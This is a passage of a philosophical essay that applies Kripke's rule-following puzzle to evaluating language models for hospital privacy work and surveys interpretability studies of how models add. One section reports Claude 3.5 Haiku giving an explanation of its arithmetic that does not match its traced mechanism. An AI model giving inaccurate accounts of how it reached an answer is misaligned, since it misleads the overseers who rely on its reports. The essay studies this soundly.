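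Kripke found the argument in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who worried that any course of action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation of the rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, Kripke presented the argument as a problem that had struck him, and endorsed neither it nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein.

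### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is 68 + 57. Imagine a woman who has done plenty of addition but has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some largest number that they have added, so 57 is only a convenient choice.) She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "+" for a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

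x quus y = 5, otherwise

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is correct in arithmetic because it is the sum of 68 and 57, but it is the correct answer to her question only if "+", as she has been using it, stands for addition. The sceptic disputes only the second kind of correctness.

The 57 whole numbers from 0 to 56 make 3,249 possible sums of two numbers, and plus and quus agree on all of them. If she had done every one correctly, her record would still fit both functions. It would also fit infinitely many others, such as one that gives 6 where quus gives 5, or one that first differs from addition at 58. If she did more sums, some functions that fit her record would still differ from addition on larger numbers.

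The sceptic lets her remember her whole past perfectly and cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the obvious candidates don't. She never told herself in advance that 68 + 57 is 125. She meant to apply the same function as before, but in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke points out that he had given himself only finitely many examples of that function.

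A satisfactory answer has to meet two conditions. First, it must distinguish addition from every rival rule, which means settling the right answer for every pair of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition. This condition alone is hard to meet. Second, it must explain why she *should* answer 125, not just why she does. This is the normativity condition, and philosophers disagree about how much it demands. Some think that meaning something by a word creates obligations about how to use it, while others require only that her answer not be an unjustified guess.

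Quus looks odd because nobody would have a use for it, but regulations often define functions of the same shape. HIPAA gives hospitals a list of details to remove from records so that the records no longer identify anyone. Under this method, a hospital may keep a patient's age if it is 89 or below, but it must remove any higher age or replace it with "90 or older". Suppose a model has learned the simpler, incorrect rule of leaving every age alone. It will still handle every patient under 90 correctly, and a children's hospital could test it on a million records without finding a mistake.

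### Instructions, habits and simplicity

The woman might say that she learned a procedure, not a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more marbles. She can explain "count" by some further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

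A more promising reply appeals to her dispositions, meaning what she would say if asked. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, she may be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 before anyone asks her. On this view, called dispositionalism, she means addition because she is disposed to give sums. Her dispositions give her many more facts to cite than her record does, and they rule out the original version of quus.

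One of Kripke's objections to this is that her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can define a function that agrees with addition wherever she has a disposition and gives 5 everywhere else. A dispositionalist could reply that she would give the sum if she had a longer life and a bigger brain. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person would say after such changes, and that she might go mad. If the dispositionalist specifies that she would still be carrying out her intention to add, this assumes what is in dispute.

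The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended the idea with the example of a glass that would break if struck near the star Alpha Centauri, even though no glass could survive the journey, so dispositions can evidently extend to situations that will never arise. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same kind of object there as here, but a woman given a brain the size of the universe would no longer be the same kind of creature. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but that is not evidence that she has any talent for chess now.

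Mistakes cause a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19, much like the adder with the cut wire. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function matches the answers she is disposed to give, then 28 is the right answer for that function, and she can never make a mistake. Jared Warren has tried to avoid this by counting only her clear-headed answers and requiring that almost all of them be sums. According to the encyclopedia, she could still mean some other function and make clear-headed errors in applying it.

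Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the dispositional account came down to the point that a disposition is a fact about what a person *would* say, while the sceptic asked what she *should* say. A test record raises a modest version of this difficulty. It contains a model's outputs, and a reader needs a standard from elsewhere to call any of them a mistake.

David Lewis thought the sceptic's puzzle had a simple solution. Someone who adds keeps doing the same thing when the numbers get large, while someone who follows quus does something different. Addition is therefore the more natural function, and the one we should take her to mean. Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea of naturalness, which Lewis developed for properties such as electric charge, applies to mathematical functions. Even if it does, it won't help the hospital much, because choosing the most natural rule would lead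 the hospital to conclude that the model's rule is to leave all ages alone, which is illegal.

Other philosophers reject the sceptic's demand. Some hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nobody can explain in simpler terms. John McDowell argues that the puzzle arises only if understanding a rule always requires interpreting it, which he denies. These replies may be right about people, but they assume that people understand rules, and a buyer testing a machine cannot start by assuming that the machine does.

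### Calculators under the same test

The sceptic can reply to someone who says that "+" means whatever function a calculator computes. If they mean the machine's program, he can reinterpret its symbols, as he did with "count". If they mean the physical device, Kripke replies that it is finite and can break, as DeLancey summarises in *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*.

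An eight-digit calculator accepts only finitely many pairs of numbers, so its behaviour fits infinitely many functions that differ on longer numbers. When a wire melts and the machine gives a wrong answer, Kripke says that we call this a malfunction because of what the designer intended. The melted wire is as much a part of the physical machine as the intact ones, and a designer might have wanted it to melt for some odd purpose, in which case the machine would be working perfectly.

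An eight-bit register can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a program adds 200 and 100 in one, the total doesn't fit, and the register ends up holding 44, which is 300 − 256. This is a serious bug in a payroll program, but a programmer may rely on the same behaviour of the circuit to compute checksums, which detect errors in copied data.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, concludes that no physical feature of a computer can determine whether it is adding or following quus, however many outputs it produces. He may be right about what the machine *means* by its symbols. But a buyer mostly wants to know which numbers will appear on the display, and the physical features of a working adder determine that. An inspector who checked the columns and their connections would find any mechanism that treats numbers above 57 differently.

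The sceptic can still invent functions that differ from addition on nine-digit numbers, but nobody can enter such numbers on an eight-digit machine. He can also ask why a particular output counts as an error. A calculator's maker has published what the machine is for, and everyone agrees about arithmetic, so nobody seriously argued that the faulty Pentium was correctly computing some other function. The inspector must assume that the wires will behave tomorrow as they do today, which is an ordinary assumption about electronics, and engineers can measure how often it fails. None of this answers Kripke's sceptic, but the calculator's owner can ignore him because the owner's confidence rests on how the machine works as well as on its past answers.

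### Whether a calculator adds at all

The philosopher Fred Dretske went further than Kripke. In a 1985 address he argued that calculators do not add, and that we use them as tools to add. His reason, given in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske 1986), was that computers do not deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them. An abacus makes this plausible, since few people would say that its beads add, even though someone sliding them correctly will get the right total.

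Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, starts from two claims that most people accept: calculating is a kind of thinking, and his calculator, Cal, calculates. Together they imply that Cal thinks, which most people deny. Hauser defends this conclusion by applying to people the standards that might exclude Cal. For example, if calculating requires consciousness, I can't confirm that anyone but me has ever calculated, because I can't observe their consciousness.

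Dretske's standard is better because other people can observe whether something meets it. He held that a word has meaning for someone partly through causal links to what it stands for, as "dog" is linked to the sight and sound of dogs. A computer that stores the sentence "dogs are animals" has no such links. Hauser objects that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she could not see or hear, and those words still had meaning for her. Numbers are even harder for Dretske to explain, since nobody can see or hear them. If being able to count things in the world is enough to give numbers meaning, Hauser says, then Cal meets the standard, because it can count key presses.

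Hauser also imagines programming his laptop to do sums by Cal's procedure. It would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't, just because the laptop can also do other things. Hauser concludes that if he, the laptop and Cal all follow the same procedure, they all add in the same sense. In comments published with an earlier version of the essay in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), the computer scientist William Rapaport replied that calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense of the word.

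Hauser is right that a standard should apply to people and machines alike, but his argument from a shared procedure has no force against Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what makes it the same procedure. The argument works much better against the popular contrast between calculators and language models. People who say that a model can't follow rules because its symbols mean nothing to it have to say the same about a calculator, as Dretske did. Calculators are more trustworthy than language models for some reason other than understanding numbers.

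### A model that has passed every test

Tanswell and Berg apply Kripke's argument to language models that write mathematical proofs. They suppose that a future model meets any standard of reliability we choose, such as a perfect score on tests. It was still trained on finitely many examples, which fit infinitely many patterns. The model may therefore have learned a pattern that differs from the mathematicians' in some untested case. The difference could arise even with small numbers, as in their example of a model that gives 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.

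Tanswell and Berg assume that language models don't follow rules at all, not even deviant ones. They compare the situation to a random number generator that happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence fits the rule "add 2", but no sensible person would bet much on 16 coming next. They allow that people could become almost completely certain of a very reliable model's results, but they compare this certainty to the kind that the Miller–Rabin test gives, not the kind that a proof gives. That comparison is too favorable to the model, because the Miller–Rabin test has a proven limit on its errors and a perfect test score doesn't provide one.

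People also learn addition from finitely many examples, so one could object that a human mathematician might have learned a deviant concept too. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have very similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows deviations among them are rare and easy to correct. Mathematics depends on this widespread agreement in judgement. A language model is more like an alien intelligence, and models already respond in strange, unpredictable ways. Tanswell and Berg therefore call their argument "targeted" rather than sceptical, because they think that a model, given how it works, might really deviate.

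This reply changes the argument more than they admit. They began by claiming that deviation is always possible, which is true of everyone, and they end by claiming that it is a serious risk, which depends on evidence. Some of their evidence is out of date. They report that early models could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3 or √23, but also that newer models do much better, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both claimed gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. More importantly, they asked us to imagine a model that passes every test. Such a model would provide little evidence of strange behaviour, so they would have to rely on the difference in biology and culture alone.

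People who share biology and schooling can still learn the wrong rule. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, whichever is on top. They get 52 − 38 = 26, which is wrong, but they also get 58 − 32 = 26, which is correct. Such a child can have a perfect record on subtraction problems that don't require borrowing. But teachers have seen this mistake many times, and they know which problem will expose it. Because children go wrong in a fairly small number of familiar ways, a teacher can learn a lot about a child from a short test. We learn less about a language model from the same test, because nobody has an equally good list of the ways a model may go wrong.

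In this weaker form, the reply still gives a reason to demand more evidence from a model than from a person with the same score. It doesn't show that machines must remain untrustworthy because they are unlike us. A calculator shares no biology or culture with its owner, and we trust it because engineers know how it works. Tanswell and Berg also overstate how alien language models are when they write that models share none of the community or coordination that people rely on. A model's training text is a huge record of people adding, explaining and correcting one another. This doesn't guarantee that a model will extend the examples as people would, but it gives the model more evidence of how people calculate than an alien would have.

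### Whether correction supplies the rule

Tanswell and Berg's appeal to agreement resembles the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein. That solution replaces the search for a fact inside the woman with conditions under which other people may say that she means addition. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and her mistakes are not bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, while 115 looks like a forgotten carry. Such judgments are useful because someone buying five apples needs to know whether the grocer counts as everyone else does. Critics object that the community seems to need a rule for deciding when two answers agree, and the sceptic could question that rule in the same way.

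By this standard, a model could mean addition just by agreeing with us and making only humanlike mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026), which also tested models on long sums, argues that this leaves out the practice speakers belong to, in which people go on correcting each other. A model under test is instead compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of past judgements.

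Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the strongest claim of this kind. When a person asserts something, others can ask for reasons, and the speaker may have to withdraw the claim or take the blame for it. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model only the human side does any of this, since the person decides whether the model's output is correct and people bear the consequences if it isn't. On this view, following a rule requires a position within a practice and is not an ability, so no test could show that a model follows a rule, however capable the model becomes. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

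Training by feedback arguably already provides a practice of correction. People rate a model's answers, or a program checks them, and the developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more answers like the good ones. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a child learning the word "table" in much the same way: her parents reward her when she calls a table a "table" and correct her when she calls a chair one. Fenoglio regards a model's training signals as mere causes of its behaviour, but the child's first lessons could be described the same way.

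The important differences come later. As she grows up, the child asks whether a workbench counts as a table, objects when someone corrects her wrongly, and corrects her younger brother. A pupil who loses a mark for answering 125 can work through the sum with the teacher and get the mark back. In ordinary feedback training, the model cannot appeal a rating, so if the raters misunderstand the privacy regulations, training pushes the model towards the same misunderstanding. Developers currently arrange training this way, but they could let a model dispute a rating, have a lawyer consider its reasons, and change the rating when the model was right. It is hard to say how much of this would be enough for Fenoglio, so the question is best left open.

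A hospital also has its own practice of correction. HIPAA requires it to train its staff and sanction those who break the rules. If a clerk wrongly sends a record to a patient's employer, the privacy officer can explain the mistake, and the clerk will probably handle the next request differently. If a model drafts the same wrong answer, the officer can fix the draft, but the model's weights normally don't change until the developer retrains it, so it may repeat the mistake in another conversation. Any government penalty falls on the hospital or its contractors. The hospital's practice therefore determines which of the model's answers are wrong but does little to change the answers the model gives.

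It also works only if someone notices the mistakes. Tanswell and Berg use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the main work and a person watches it for errors. People are bad at staying alert for something that rarely happens. A privacy officer who has approved 500 good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, so a more reliable model's remaining errors can be harder to catch.

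Fenoglio's conclusion matters when the hospital decides who is responsible for an answer. The hospital can't use it to estimate how often the answers will be wrong, because the argument is meant to hold however capable the model is. A calculator has no position in any practice of giving reasons either, but it adds very well. The argument also assumes that no fact about an isolated system settles which norms apply to it. Fenoglio takes the debate about rules to have shown this, but many philosophers reject it. Dispositionalists, for example, think that facts about a single speaker can settle which norms apply to that speaker.

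### Which mistakes to expect

Kripke's problem applies equally to the hospital's lawyers, its clerks and its pocket calculators. No test score could solve it for any of them, so it is a poor reason for rejecting a language model in particular. The hospital's more practical problem is working out which wrong rules a language model is likely to have learned, given how it was made.

A test of a language model needn't check for quus, because ordinary text doesn't treat 57 as special and so gives no reason to expect training to produce a break there. A break between three-digit and four-digit numbers is more plausible. Tanswell and Berg mention that early models such as GPT-3.5 could not reliably calculate beyond three digits. GPT-3.5 received long numbers in pieces of up to three digits, which may have contributed to the problem. A threshold is worth testing when the way the system is built gives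 us a reason to expect one there.

The rule about ages is worth testing for the same reason. Most patients are under 90, so a model could have learned from many examples in which the age stayed in the record. Some states give hospitals less time than HIPAA's 30 days to provide copies of records, and in 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed shortening the federal limit to 15 days. A model may have mixed up these deadlines, since text about all of them is in circulation. Tanswell and Berg also warn that a model may have seen standard exam questions during training. A vendor that took its 2,000 questions from public guidance on HIPAA may have tested little besides memorization.

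A test question is useful to the extent that these possibilities would lead to different answers. The hospital learns more about the rule on ages from one record of a 93-year-old patient than from another 10,000 records of younger patients. It learns more about the deadline from a request that has waited 31 days than from one that arrived last week. The hospital could therefore check, for each of the vendor's 2,000 questions, which wrong rule would have produced a wrong answer. If none would have, the correct answer adds very little evidence.

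This method finds only the deviations that someone has thought of, and nobody would think of the 1,389th line of a proof. Testing a random sample of the hospital's real questions can also catch mistakes that nobody predicted, if they are common enough to turn up in the sample. Neither method will catch a deviation that is both rare and unexpected. The inspector of an adding circuit can rule out such deviations without guessing what they are, by tracing how the machine gets from the two numbers to the total.

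## Looking inside a model for the rule of addition

Researchers have tried to inspect language models in the same way. They often choose addition, because everyone agrees on the answers and a short program can produce thousands of problems. They interfere with the model while it works, much as Kevin Meng's team did when they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The researchers' main tool is *activation patching*. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The researchers run it on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and save the activity of every component. They then run 226 − 68 again, but overwrite one component's activity with its saved activity from 21 + 17. If the model still answers 158 with the same probability, that component probably contributes little. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component was passing on information about the numbers.

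Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give each component a score:

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

Here P is a probability before the swap and P\* is the same probability after it. If the swap cut the probability of 158 from 90% to 30% and raised the probability of 38 from 0.1% to 0.2%, the score would be ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5. The components with the highest average scores over many problems form a *circuit*. To check that they have found enough components, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average activity over many arithmetic problems. This removes information about the particular numbers from the rest of the model, so whatever the model can still do must come from the circuit.

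### A small network that adds by rotation

In one of the best-known early results, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a single-layer transformer trained only on modular addition. In modular addition, totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In this network, the totals wrapped round at 113 instead of 12. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and then combined the two rotations.

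A point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. If the two numbers have angles α and β, the total has the angle α + β, and a network can get its coordinates from those of the two numbers:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The model applies the same operation to all 12,769 pairs of numbers, without a table of sums or carrying. Davies required this kind of common mechanism for tacit knowledge.

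Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that other small networks trained on modular addition use a different method, called the Pizza algorithm. So even tiny networks can reach the same answers by different methods, as Block's two multipliers do. A general language model is harder to analyze because it learned arithmetic from scattered examples in ordinary text and uses the same weights for everything else.

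### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin's team studied four general models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The team had not trained any of them specially for arithmetic. Each model treats short numbers as single tokens, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step.

In the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other components with their averages, these heads and layers kept 96% of the correct answer's score, measured relative to the model's leading token. Each neuron in an MLP layer is a number that rises when the input matches some pattern, and the higher it rises, the more it pushes the scores of certain tokens up or down. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers,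 or 1.5%, mattered much.

Many of the neurons followed simple patterns. One fired on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others fired when the first number was even, or when the answer left a certain remainder when divided by a small number. The researchers call these patterns *heuristics*. Their sorting program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

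Several rough rules can together produce an exact answer. For 68 + 57, one neuron might raise the model's score for every total from 120 to 129, another for multiples of 5, and a third for odd numbers. Only 125 gets all three boosts.

The researchers tested this account by disabling neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in earlier versions of Pythia saved during training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely".

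That conclusion is a little too strong. The team looked for heuristics that people can recognise, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with one by more than 60%, so the labels are much neater than the neurons' actual behaviour. Their account also explains the model's mistakes poorly. They expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching neurons, but the problems it got wrong had more of them on average. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on those problems, but that doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

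A more basic question is how a neuron can fire when the answer lies between 150 and 180. Something must already have combined 226 and 68, at least roughly, and the list of heuristics doesn't identify it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that language models add by an algorithm much like Nanda's.

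They started with how the models represent numbers. After GPT-J's first layer, they found that nine quantities capture most of what the model uses about a number a:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The number therefore has a position on a line and on each of four circles. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the line with all four circles a helix.

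They propose that the model adds by turning these circles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is worth 36°, so 68 sits at 288° and 57 at 252°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5, the last digit of 125. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is worth 3.6°, and the same addition gives 90°, the position of 25. The line then only has to place the total nearer 125 than 25. The model needs no separate step for carrying. If it could read the T = 100 circle perfectly, it wouldn't need the smaller ones, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on that circle that a little noise would turn 25 into 26. On the smaller circles they are at least 36° apart.

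The evidence for the helix itself is good. The researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with a helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's full original activity. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

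GPT-J's activity at the equals sign also fits a helix for the total. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to that position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the middle layers get from two helices to one. They suspect that the model uses the formula for cos(α + β), but they could not isolate it. A lookup table with helices as entries would produce the same patterns before and after this step. Their evidence for how the model stores numbers is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it adds by rotation.

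Other results are also consistent with a different method, or with several. When the researchers kept 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced the activity of the rest with its average, the model still completed 80% of the test problems. When they replaced the activity of the kept neurons with values from their own formula, the model achieved about three quarters of that performance. The unmodified GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums up to 99 + 99 right, and Pythia gets 77.2%. Llama is the most accurate of the three at 98%, but the helix for the total explains its behaviour least well.

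The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with the total at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin's team would call a neuron whose activity rises for every total divisible by 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads one of the circles. The teams differ over whether a single process produces the total, and neither has found the step that would settle the question.

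### Columns without a carry

The schoolbook method adds column by column, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for a similar division inside models. They searched for groups of neurons whose activity depended mainly on the units, the tens or the hundreds, then replaced one group's activity at a time with its activity from a different sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the model runs the first sum with the units group's activity taken from the second, it should answer 573.

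In Llama 3 8B, the swap worked in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the version with 70 billion weights, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the swap changed the answer, it mostly changed only the intended digit, so the groups seem to be separate. In the smaller model, about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers belonged to one of these groups, so this description is much less specific than Nikankin's 1.5%.

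Baeumel's team built these problems so that nothing needed carrying, which is true of only about a third of sums of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit total. They also took the activity of the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231, which makes 578. If the units group also carried the 1, the answer would become 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, with the new last digit and no carry. The team concludes that some other mechanism, which they did not identify, probably handles carries.

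They also examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, so it must start with the hundreds. Just before it wrote the first digit, it had a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that soon faded, and none for the units. The team thinks the tens group may check whether a carry is coming. If the model looks only one column ahead, it should have trouble with 248 + 355. The tens add up to 9, which suggests no carry, but the units add up to 13 and carry 1 into the tens, making 10, so the first digit is 6, not 5. Few testers would think to try that sum without some idea of the mechanism.

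Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Nikankin's heuristics may be parts of these columns. In a small sample, a neuron that fired for totals from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that fired for even totals belonged to the units group. This is plausible, but it does not explain the carry.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a different kind of analysis, which examined how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using parts called *features*, which are easier to interpret than single neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model did the sum.

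Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the total. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for totals near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for totals ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

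This explains how a model could add correctly without carrying, even when the schoolbook method requires a carry. In that method, the carry decides between 85 and 95, while Claude uses its rough estimate to decide. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, but an estimate of 89 would lead to the wrong answer, 85.

The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 resembles one cell of the addition table that children memorise, but the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical observations where the next number should be 45, because the measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume was for 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 +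 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Asking the model how it did it

The researchers also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in an ordinary conversation. It answered 95, and they asked how it got there. Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. When the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before, with two paths and no sign of the method Claude had described.

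Claude probably gave this explanation because people explain sums that way in its training text. It learned to explain addition from those examples, but it learned to add through small adjustments to its weights that made correct totals more likely. Training did not require its explanation to match its method. Claude's reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model had just added them.

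This is one sum in one model, but it shows that a fluent explanation can correctly justify an answer and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Suppose a vendor demonstrates its system by asking why it withheld a record, and the model cites the right regulation. The hospital's lawyers can usefully check whether that regulation justifies the decision, but the citation isn't evidence that the model withheld the record because of the regulation. It might have done so because the request mentioned an employer, and then given the reason a privacy officer would give.

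When a model writes out its steps before it answers, however, the steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether they do, for example by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The same sum in digits, words and code

To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a model must use the same mechanism however the question is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three small Llama models the same problems in bare symbols, as word problems and in Python code. The wording made a large difference to accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 96.9% of the same 2,520 multiplications correctly in code, 75.4% in bare symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

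They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, then kept those that were important in all three. For addition, keeping between 100 and 500 of these shared neurons per layer, and replacing the activations of the other neurons in the later layers with their averages, preserved nearly all of the correct answer's score. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. The shared neurons mostly did similar work in each format, although only 54% of those for addition fell into exactly the same types in all three.

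Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format and fails when this circuit ends up in the wrong state.

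The first half of this conclusion is well supported. But the copied neurons are in the later layers, where the model raises the score of the answer, and by then the successful run had already found the answer. Copying them may supply the answer without fixing whatever went wrong. The mistake could come from an earlier stage that differs between formats, such as working out from a story which numbers to add.

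Other work gives some reason to suspect the earlier stages. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) stripped Llama 3 8B down until the numbers could reach the end of the prompt in only two layers, about halfway through the model. This version solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right, but only 31% of problems of the form A − B + C. Naganna and colleagues report that the same stripped-down circuit fails on word problems and code, which seem to need extra components to interpret the question.

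Štefánik and colleagues trained small programs, called *probes*, to read the value of a number from a model's activity. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary prose, while probes trained on prose worked on both. Nearly everything researchers know about addition in these models comes from artificial prompts, so it may not apply to the prose that a hospital's staff will write.

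### Which grade the evidence supports

Whether heuristics amount to tacit knowledge depends on the rule, because Davies's test applies to one pattern at a time. One such rule is that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5, which covers 200 of the 10,000 sums up to 99 + 99. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single feature appears to be used for all of these sums, and also for working out minutes and dates. Replacing it changes the last digit in the expected way. This is good evidence that the model has tacit knowledge of part of addition, the table for last digits.

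The evidence for tacit knowledge of addition as a whole is weaker. The model estimates the size of the total, and it gets the exact answer only if the estimate is close enough. These models probably have tacit knowledge of some parts of addition, and over a limited range of numbers those parts together produce behaviour that mostly conforms to the rest of the rule. If someone isolated the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, we could credit the models with tacit knowledge of addition as a whole within that range. None of the studies found an explicit rule.

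A calculator can also be described as a collection of small rules, since each full adder handles only eight combinations of inputs. But the adder's wiring works the same way in every column and ensures that correct columns give a correct total. Heuristic neurons each add a little to the scores of many tokens, and nothing ensures that the right token gets the highest score. A neuron for totals between 150 and 180 also contributes nothing to 4,912 + 3,377, so success on short numbers gives little reason to expect success on longer ones.

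Heuristics are least reliable near a rule's cutoff. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare quantities, such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. On close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference between the quantities explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred one answer over the other. A formula that used only which number was bigger and which unit was bigger explained 76%. The study covered lengths and weights, but checking a delay of five weeks against a limit of 30 days is a similar problem.

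### From addition to a legal rule

A hospital should not assume that anyone has found a comparable circuit for a provision of HIPAA. The models in these studies are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, and even for these models the researchers relied on conditions that legal questions rarely meet. Their problems were a few tokens long and had one correct answer, which a program could check. They could change 57 to 17 and know exactly how the output should change. Changing one fact in a patient's request may raise a different legal question, and lawyers may disagree about the answer.

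Researchers can also use these methods outside arithmetic. Anthropic's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the condition was not mentioned in the prompt. When the team suppressed them, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. The researchers call this a single brief case study and warn against using it to justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. The experiment also shows only that the model connects a condition with its symptoms, which is closer to knowing a fact than to applying a rule.

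The 30-day deadline would be a better place to start, because counting days has a right answer. A vendor with access to its model's weights could compare a request that has waited 29 days with one that has waited 31, and look for a component that reverses the model's verdict when that component's activity is swapped between the two requests. The vendor would then have to show that the same component does this in other wordings and has no effect on other deadlines. Research on how models add 36 and 59 is not a substitute for this experiment.

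## Testing whether a model applies a rule it can state

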